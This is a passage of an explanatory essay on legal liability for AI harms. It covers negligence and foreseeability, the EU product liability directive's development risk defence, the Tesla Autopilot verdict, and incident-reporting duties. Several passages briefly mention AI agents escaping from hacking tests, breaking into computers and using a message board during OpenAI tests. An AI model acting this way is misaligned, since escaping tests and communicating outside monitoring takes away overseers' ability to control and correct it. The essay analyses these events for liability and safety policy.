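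In England, the most detailed guidance comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement, which is not binding, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and sets out how the taskforce expects English courts to apply existing law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the position is largely unchanged from the earlier draft. Existing contract and negligence law will govern most cases, and the taskforce expects English law to be flexible enough for the new ones.

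Two of its conclusions are especially relevant to unforeseen behaviour. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes autonomously. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream. For a highly autonomous agent built on a general-purpose model, the first conclusion makes the developer's liability more likely and the second makes it less likely. A court would have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, which depends partly on what had already happened elsewhere.

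### How one incident makes the next foreseeable

Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. Once an accident becomes public, even a competitor's, a careful company in the same business should know about it. A company that later has a similar accident will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Many lawyers in early cases like this said they had not known that an AI system could make things up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) describes how this excuse has become much less persuasive. Similar cases followed in several countries, and since 2024 professional bodies such as the American Bar Association have told lawyers to learn about the risk, so a lawyer who files an invented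 case today can hardly call it unforeseeable.

Restrepo and colleagues also offer a technical reason to expect such errors. In a mathematical model of one part of a language model, the output changes from correct statements to false ones at a point they can calculate in advance. In their example, the change comes after six correct statements, so a lawyer who checked only the beginning would miss it. They admit that the model is a deliberate simplification, and it cannot predict when a real system will invent a case. Their legal conclusion does not depend on it, because the long record of invented cases is already enough warning.

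Under Hand's formula, reports of past accidents can change whether a developer is negligent. Suppose a break-in by an AI agent would do £5 million of damage, and monitoring a test costs £1,000. If developers reasonably put the chance of a break-in at 1 in 100,000, then $P \times L$ is only £50, and a developer who does not monitor the test is not negligent. If reports of real break-ins raise a reasonable estimate to 1 in 1,000, $P \times L$ becomes £5,000, and the same developer is negligent. A report may also describe what would have prevented the accident, which makes it easier to prove that a reasonable precaution existed.

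Now that OpenAI has published its account of the Hugging Face breach, a developer that tests agents' hacking skills without monitoring them would find it very hard to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. A letting company could argue this more easily, because its staff have little reason to read about security tests. The account is also weak evidence that other kinds of harm were foreseeable. Reports of agents breaking into computers do not make it foreseeable that an agent will injure someone, unless the computers control something dangerous.

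Courts judge negligence by what the defendant could reasonably have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men sued after being paralysed following spinal anaesthetics at a hospital in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which had probably seeped in through cracks too small to see. Doctors did not generally know about this danger until 1951. The judges agreed that doing the same in 1954 would be negligent, but Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the men lost. The first people harmed by a new kind of AI failure could lose for the same reason, even if the company could easily afford to compensate them.

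## Strict liability and the defence that a defect could not be discovered

The two men in *Roe* lost because the hospital had not been careless by the standards of 1947. Under *strict liability*, a defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems apply this rule to products. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker did anything wrong.

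Foresight still matters under strict liability. Whether a product is defective depends partly on how the maker could expect people to use it. In most of Europe, a maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the relevant time. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*.

The main European rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. Member states have to pass their own laws to put the new rules into effect.

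### When software is defective

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. According to the recitals from the legislative file, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, this applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

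Under the directive, only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. If a defect in the AI agent made it turn off the heating, the neighbour could claim against the agent's maker for a flooded home without proving carelessness. The installer could not claim under it for the deleted customer records, however foreseeable the break-in was.

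Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including:

- the reasonably foreseeable use of the product;
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale;
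- the time when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than the sale.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns to save time by driving close to the edge of the stairs, then falls on a toddler. The maker cannot simply reply that the robot did not drive like this when it left the factory, because the ability to learn was part of the product.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is a judgement about what the manufacturer could have expected, so a manufacturer gains nothing by never having thought about a use. The rule on modified products, however, depends on what the manufacturer actually foresaw. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the original manufacturer did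 not foresee it in its risk assessment. A manufacturer that includes a likely modification in its risk assessment may therefore remain the only one a victim can sue.

### Proving a defect

A victim would struggle to find a defect among the millions of parameters of a neural network. Article 9 therefore allows a claimant with a plausible case to obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, such as test results or logs. Under Article 10, courts must presume that a product was defective in three situations:

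- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that type of damage, which could include a duty under the AI Act;
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If a driverless car hits a closed gate on a clear day, the third presumption means the victim does not have to explain which part of the software failed. Courts also presume that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

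Claimants who still face excessive difficulties because of technical complexity only have to show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Knowledge that was available to someone

To use the development risk defence in Article 11, the maker must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

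The dispute was about the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law. The Act allows the defence if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a producer might escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not identified any British judgment that applied the Act this way, and the Act itself required judges to interpret it in line with the directive. *Commission v UK*, a case note by the research institute BIICL, comments that the Commission would have been wiser to wait for such a judgment.

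The court's definition of knowledge has mattered more than the result. It includes the most advanced knowledge in any field, even if no company in the maker's industry uses it. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the law presumes that the maker was informed. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the maker put the product into circulation. The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means. A paper in a physics journal would presumably count against a maker of medical scanners, but a result in a competitor's private files probably would not. A report that one hospital had sent to a dozen doctors would be harder to classify.

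The test for this defence is stricter than the one for negligence. A small developer can lose the defence because of a paper from another field, even if it reasonably overlooked that paper.

### An insulin pump and a migraine drug

In an invented case, a company sells insulin pumps in February 2027. Software in each pump calculates doses from a glucose sensor's readings, and the company can send updates to all the pumps. A common migraine drug makes the sensor read too high, so the pump gives too much insulin. A laboratory publishes this effect on 1 August, and a court accepts that nobody could have discovered it earlier. The company corrects the software in December. By then, three people who bought pumps in February have been injured: Anna on 1 June, Ben on 3 August and Clara on 1 November.

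The software is a product, it went on sale after 8 December 2026, and all three claims are for personal injury. The company could expect some people with diabetes to take migraine drugs. A pump that gives them an overdose does not provide the safety they are entitled to expect, so it is probably defective under Article 7. An overdose of insulin typically causes dangerously low blood sugar, so the court would presume the defect caused the injuries. The December update does not prove the defect, since a product is not defective merely because a better version appears later.

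Article 11 gives the company a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, but the pump's defect was present from the beginning. The defence would also fail if an update in April had caused the problem, because manufacturers cannot use it for defects that result from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within their control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it never sends any.

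That exception does not affect the development risk defence, so the company can still argue that it could not have discovered the defect. This argument will probably succeed against Anna but should fail against Clara, because by November the effect had been public for three months and the company still controlled the pumps.

The defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on whether there was time to repair it, so Ben should win if the article was accessible on 1 August. In a negligence claim, a court would hardly call the delay careless, because no company could write and test a safe correction in two days.

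| | Date of injury | Could anyone have discovered the defect by then? | Likely result with the defence | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 June | No | Loses | Wins |
| Ben | 3 August | Yes, for two days | Wins | Wins |
| Clara | 1 November | Yes, for three months | Wins | Wins |

These results depend on how courts read the word "or" in Article 11, which refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. The company could argue that it may choose the date of sale. If a court agreed, Ben and Clara would lose too, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the rule that makes manufacturers liable for missing safety updates. Anna could argue that the period of control includes August, so the defence fails against her as well. A court would more likely ignore anything discovered after her injury, since a later discovery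 could not have protected her. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time of sale counted, and the defence would have defeated all three claims. The new rule gives makers of updatable products a strong reason to follow research after the sale. But it may also let a company fix the date at which knowledge counts by giving up its ability to send updates, which would leave its customers with a product that nobody can repair.

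### Discovering a defect in a learned model

It is less clear what it means to discover a defect in a neural network. Anyone who showed a white dog to the classifier that called white dogs cats would have found the mistake, and in that sense nearly every failure is discoverable. But developers cannot test every input, so a company could argue that no known scientific method can find all the failures of a learned model. If courts accepted this argument, the defence would cover much of the harm such models cause.

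The English judgment in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), on the 1985 rules, supports the opposite view. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood was infected, but at first had no test to show which bags. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, a company could not rely on the defence just because it could not predict which images its classifier would get wrong.

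Whether a defect could have been discovered depends, like foreseeability, on how specifically the defect is described. Before COVID-19 existed, nobody could have discovered that the X-ray classifier from early 2019 would mistake it for ordinary pneumonia. But engineers could have tested the classifier on any disease missing from its list of labels and discovered that it gave unknown diseases a label from the list. If courts used the broader description, the defence would apply only to kinds of failure that nobody had yet described, which are probably rare.

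### How member states are adopting the directive

The directive generally prohibits national rules that are stricter or more lenient, but Article 18 makes an exception for the development risk defence. A country that already excludes the defence may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the country may have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion.

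Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Act keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products, because the government's draft did, as Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports, and parliament changed only the draft's disclosure rule. Courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software companies. If a third party refuses, the court may impose penalties but does not presume a defect. Under a new procedure, an expert can examine source code or training data first, and the other side may never see it.

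Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, keeping the defence but limiting its use for medicines. Finland had only a draft bill when Faegre Drinker reviewed progress in June 2026, but had confirmed that it would exclude the defence, as its earlier law did. On the same facts, Anna would therefore probably win under Finnish law and lose under German law. She would probably also lose in Hungary, because a pump is not a medicine.

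The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts also kept the defence. Sweden and Finland proposed removing the word "excessive" from the rule on technical difficulties, which would make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption. It is doubtful whether the directive allows this, since it permits no stricter national rules outside its stated exceptions. In June, 13 countries, including France, Spain and Poland, had not yet taken meaningful public steps to adopt the directive.

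### The British consultation

The Consumer Protection Act still applies in Britain, where the EU's new directive has no effect. Northern Ireland will adopt the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals, listed in *Product liability*, resemble the EU's rules in several respects. They would extend the definition of a product to software and AI systems, including those supplied by download, and introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect.

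The commission proposes to keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. Freshfields reports that the project's terms of reference raised the possibility of amending one of them, the development risk defence, because many companies can update their software after the sale. If British law continued to consider only what was known at the time of supply, the maker could use this defence against someone like Clara however long it had ignored a danger published later. Clara might still sue in negligence, but she would have to prove fault. The commission expects to publish its recommendations in late 2027.

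### Foreseeable risks in American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and many states include foresight in the definition of a defective design. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida explains Florida's two tests. Under the *risk-utility test*, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided "the foreseeable risks of harm", and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use.

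Anna would lose under the risk-utility test because nobody could have foreseen the effect of the migraine drug. The company would not have to prove this, whereas in Europe it has to prove that the defect could not have been discovered. She might do better under the consumer-expectation test, which requires the use to be foreseeable but not the risk. Under either test, a Florida claimant has to show that the defect existed while the manufacturer still had the product. The European directive has largely dropped that requirement for software within a manufacturer's control.

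The order comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a set of features that steers the car and controls its speed. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake for them. It drove through the junction and hit the parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

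Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. This road was therefore outside the system's operational design domain, but the software still let drivers use automatic steering there. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this issue had come up in fatal Autopilot crashes since 2016. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that car makers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The victims' experts said General Motors already did so.

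Tesla argued that its design matched the state of the art in 2019 and that industry guidance left the driver to decide where to use the system. It had also warned drivers at length, and the manual said that the cruise control could cancel unexpectedly "for unforeseen reasons". However, Tesla's own records showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and that he often restored it by stopping, shifting into park and driving on.

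The judge, Beth Bloom, allowed the claim of defective design to go to a jury. She found enough evidence that the design made drivers complacent and that Tesla could have reduced these "foreseeable dangers". In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports an award of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside and blaming the driver's recklessness.

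The case would probably have turned out much the same under the European test of defect. Drivers' inattention was foreseeable and the danger had been public for years, so Tesla could not have used the development risk defence. The division of blame would matter less, however, because under Article 13 the fault of a third party such as McGee does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victims. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

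### Whether the defence is justified

The European Court of Justice linked the development risk defence to a "fair apportionment of risk" between producers and victims. In *Development risks defence in the digital age*, Izquierdo Grau describes it as one of the pillars of product liability law. Its supporters say it protects innovation. A company cannot take a specific precaution against a defect that nobody can discover, so making it pay will not prevent that defect. The company may instead decide not to sell a useful product, or may fail to find an insurer for a risk that nobody can estimate.

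Critics object that when the defence spares the maker the cost of an injury, the injured person bears it instead. Suppose an undiscoverable defect in 100,000 insulin pumps injures five people, each with losses of €400,000. Without the defence, the company could cover the total of €2 million by charging €20 more per pump. If the defence succeeds, the five people bear their own losses, although they had no way of knowing about the danger. This argument is strong when injuries are few and unrelated.

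It is weaker when one fault affects every copy of a program. If the defect injured 5,000 people in a single night, their losses would total €2 billion, or €20,000 per pump, and the company would probably go bankrupt before it paid most of them. Removing the defence would not be enough to compensate these victims. Article 8 allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme could help Anna as well as the victims of a mass failure, but the directive does not require countries to create one.

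The dispute over *Benavides* includes similar claims about innovation, although it concerns punitive damages and a known danger. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that supports business, told the appeal court that expanding punitive liability would undermine innovation in cars and public safety. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups also warned about the development of new products. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). That reply is convincing for Autopilot, because Tesla could have restricted the roads on which the system worked. It applies less directly to an undiscoverable defect, though a company that must pay for such defects has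 more reason to look for them and to release a new product gradually.

Finland's experience without the defence is some evidence that a country can manage without it. But companies usually develop products for a much larger market, so Finnish law alone may have little influence on what they develop. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance.

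For software that companies can update, the new directive has already limited the defence mainly to cases like Anna's, where someone is injured before anyone could have discovered the defect. Compensating these people would usually add little to the price of a product, so the case for keeping the defence is weaker, except in mass failures. The defence also weakens companies' incentive to share what they learn. If a maker's competitors keep their test failures and accidents private, that knowledge may not count as accessible, and the maker can rely on the defence for longer.

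## Reporting and investigating failures after deployment

When a company keeps a failure private, other companies have to discover it for themselves. They can be expected to know about it only after someone has recorded what the system did, noticed that it went wrong, reported it, found the cause and published the result. Any of these steps can fail.

### From a log to a public warning

Suppose that in 2029 forty ambulance services use the same program to rank emergency calls by urgency. During a severe asthma attack, a caller may manage only a word or two between breaths. The program mistakes these calls for accidental ones and puts them at the bottom of the queue. Its makers did not foresee this, although any experienced call handler could have warned them.

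If the services do not keep the recordings and the rankings, nobody can find out later why an ambulance was late. Even with good logs, someone has to connect a death with the program. Suppose each service handles 100,000 calls a year and the fault contributes to one death per 200,000 calls. In a given year, about 61% of the services would have no such death, 30% would have one, and 9% would have more. A single death from asthma looks like bad luck. The forty services together would have about 20 deaths a year, which is enough to show a pattern, but only someone who receives reports from all of them could see it.

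Once developers know the cause, they can correct the program, though Dietterich distinguishes easy repairs from hard ones. The repair is easy if a category was missing from the training data, as here, because developers can collect examples and retrain. It is harder if something blocks a sensor's view in a new way, as when passing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo car. Developers may then have to add sensors or make the system more cautious when it is uncertain. For a new kind of hazard, they first have to work out when it occurs, which may mean measuring something the system has never measured.

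If the makers then say nothing in public, a competitor whose program has the same gap will learn of it only when its own callers die.

### What experts said at the Athens Roundtable

In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London that year. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises the session. It reports opinions that gathered notable support, but no consensus or measurements.

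The participants thought people learn of incidents too late, mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how it had been modified, or where else it is used. Confidentiality clauses typically stop companies from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere.

The participants also complained that definitions of an incident are unclear. Some cover only proven harm, and others include near misses. They also differ on whether to count deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and whether to count gradual effects on society, such as job losses. The Future Society compares four definitions. One is from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and another from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The other two are in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian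 law on advanced AI models. Applied to three events, they give different results:

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongly ranked call leads to a death | Incident | Incident | Serious incident | Probably not covered |
| A pedestrian jumps clear of a car, unhurt | Hazard | Incident | Not covered | Not covered |
| An agent escapes from a test but does no damage | Hazard | Probably an incident | Not covered | Possibly covered |

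A narrow definition of an incident misses early warnings, but a broad one can bring in so many trivial reports that serious ones are overlooked. The Future Society recommends a broad definition under which companies must report severe incidents and may choose to report near misses.

### The European duties

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than a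 final deadline. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable models, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists their deadlines, which include updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

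| What happened | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, the deadline runs from the day the provider, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A short deadline therefore speeds up reporting but not detection. If a caller dies on 1 March and the ambulance service links the death to the program on 1 June, the report is due by 11 June.

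The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the system. It must inform the authorities before making any change that could obscure the cause. This need not delay an urgent correction much, since the provider only has to inform them and can keep a copy of the old version. The authority must act within seven days and notify the European Commission immediately. But Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report, so a competitor may never hear of the failure, and a court might not treat a confidential report as accessible knowledge.

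Some reports go to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes this office responsible, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to preserve data. It must pass information about an incident to the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

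If an X-ray classifier is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so a missed diagnosis that kills a patient would have to be reported under other rules, if at all.

It is less clear when the duties take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for AI in certain regulated products, and the 2026 amendments did not expressly postpone Article 73. But they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and users' duty to keep logs, until December 2027 or later, so few providers will have a clear duty to report before December 2027. Most systems already on the market when those rules take effect will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

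Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for monitoring high-risk systems after the sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an "early warning system" for authorities. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft's examples of malfunctions include wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. However, a malfunction counts as a serious incident only once it has led to one of the listed harms, so the system can rarely warn authorities of a problem until it has caused a first accident.

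### The American duties

California's SB 53 covers a much smaller set of events, which it calls *critical safety incidents*. These are single episodes in which a model causes or enables severe harm, for example by helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, committing crimes without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Future Society notes that the law combines incident reporting with mandatory safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. An employee may therefore be able to report an incident if the company does not. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

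The American road safety regulator uses a simpler trigger. Its standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, whether or not anyone has shown that the software was at fault. Outsiders can also use the reports, as IIHS and Jang did. But the reports omit the miles driven and any dangerous encounters that did not end in a crash.

### Biases in public databases

Public databases cover many more kinds of system, but they depend on what people notice and choose to report. Ziosi and colleagues found that they overrepresent events that attract attention. Suppose that in one year chatbots contribute to ten deaths and a credit-scoring program wrongly rejects 10,000 people. If half of the deaths but only one in 5,000 of the rejections are reported, the database will contain five deaths and two rejections, and deaths will appear to be more common.

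The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses and unverified claims, to collect weak signals early. This helps developers identify new hazards, but the database is much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. A rise in the number of entries may mean that systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. The Good-Turing estimate would not work well either, because it assumes a random sample, which these entries are not.

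The Future Society recommends mandatory reports to a national database. These would reduce this bias but not remove it, because people cannot report failures they have not noticed. The Future Society also suggests adding standard codes for AI to existing health reports, so that a doctor could record that an AI system was involved in a patient's care without having to decide whether it caused harm.

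### Near misses and the pedestrian who jumps clear

Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they can reveal a problem sooner. In the simplest kind, a car comes closer to a pedestrian than its safety margin allows. The car can record this itself if it measures the distance correctly.

Dietterich's counterfactual near miss, in which the pedestrian jumps out of the way, is harder to record. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres a second is 20 metres from the point where its path will cross a pedestrian's. The pedestrian is three metres from that point and walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second, so both will arrive in two seconds if neither reacts. After a third of a second, she sees the car and jumps back. The distance between them never falls below 2.5 metres, so a car that records a problem only when someone comes within two metres will record nothing.

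To detect the danger, the software has to estimate where she would have been if she had not reacted. Let $c(t)$ be the car's position at time $t$ and $\tilde{p}(t)$ the pedestrian's predicted position without the jump. The distance that matters is

$$d_{\text{cf}} = \min_t \lVert c(t) - \tilde{p}(t) \rVert$$

The predicted distance here is zero, although the smallest measured distance was 2.5 metres. Such predictions are difficult because many people walk briskly up to the kerb and stop there, as they intended. Software that extended every path in a straight line would record a near miss for each of them. The prediction also fails if the car does not recognise the pedestrian, which may be the fault the engineers are looking for. Dietterich lists such counterfactual hazards as a subject for future research.

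Pedestrians who have to jump out of a self-driving car's way can report near misses that its software cannot detect. A telephone number on the side of the car might therefore help the company find these incidents, if it reads the complaints and compares them with its logs.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations, known as *high-reliability organisations*, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Dietterich lists five habits that researchers have identified in them:

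- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff assume that the system has faults nobody has seen yet, and treat near misses as symptoms of them.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they try to understand a situation fully before they settle on an explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep track of what is happening at the moment.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they practise detecting errors, containing them and improvising a recovery.
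- **Deference to expertise:** in a crisis, the person who can solve the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

An organisation with these habits would probably have investigated the first badly ranked asthma call, even if the ambulance had arrived in time. At OpenAI, the people who had seen agents using a message board in May did not make the decision to resume the tests in July. Deference to expertise might have helped there, but only if the leaders had known whom to ask.

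Dietterich also draws on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who treats the teams that update a system and the regulators who supervise it as parts of the system. On this view, budget and staff cuts can disturb a system just as new objects can, and systems tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation. For example, a company that has gone a year without an accident may decide that it needs fewer people to read the logs. A rising number of near misses could reveal the drift if the company has kept the staff who count them.

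Researchers drew the list from organisations that already had good records, so it does not prove that the habits caused those records or that an AI company would get the same results by copying them.

### Whether reporting discourages candour

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet. A report can damage their reputation, attract regulators and help a victim's lawyers, and it makes the next accident easier to foresee. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $c$, that a hidden incident comes out anyway with probability $q$, and that the company then pays a further penalty $F$ for having hidden it. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

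$$c < q\,(c+F), \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > c\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company €1 million, and a company caught hiding one pays that cost plus a penalty. If one hidden incident in ten comes out, the penalty has to exceed €9 million to make hiding more expensive than disclosure on average. If half come out, it only has to exceed €1 million. Protecting whistleblowers makes hidden incidents more likely to come out, so it can encourage honesty as much as a large fine does.

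Penalties for hiding incidents don't help if a company avoids finding out about them. Reed and colleagues argue that companies will prefer not to know, because close monitoring creates evidence for liability, while minimal monitoring lets them plausibly claim ignorance. This is a serious objection to any law that only requires companies to report what they notice. The best answer is to require monitoring separately, as Article 72 does, and to have someone check that the monitoring works. Regulators can also reward candour. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, promises to take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond to a breach.

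Voluntary disclosure reduces some of the fear of punishment but lets companies choose what to reveal. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach but limited the outside investigation to a week in July. When reporting is mandatory, companies may write vague reports merely to comply. The Future Society therefore proposes trusted intermediaries that would collect sensitive reports and share them without names, as similar bodies already do in cybersecurity. It also wants exemptions from competition law for companies that exchange safety information. Competitors could learn from anonymous reports, but victims and the public could not use them to hold anyone accountable, so they cannot replace named reports of serious harm.

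Supporters of reporting often point to aviation, which The Future Society lists among the industries with decades of experience in structured reporting and shared learning. Aviation also relies on independent investigators. The NTSB, which investigates plane crashes, looked beyond the distracted operator in the Uber case and published its criticism of the company. A company investigating itself would have had less reason to do either. But investigators need someone to act on their findings. Tesla had still not acted on the NTSB's 2017 recommendation to limit where systems like Autopilot work when the Key Largo crash happened in 2019.

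The lessons may also transfer less well to AI agents than to aircraft. Reed and colleagues argue that one failure by an agent is weak evidence that the same service, or a similar one, will fail that way again, because agents make each decision afresh. This is a good reason not to expect a report to predict an agent's next action, but a weaker objection to reporting itself. Another company's agents may never leave notes on a message board, but that company can still learn from OpenAI's experience that it should monitor its tests.
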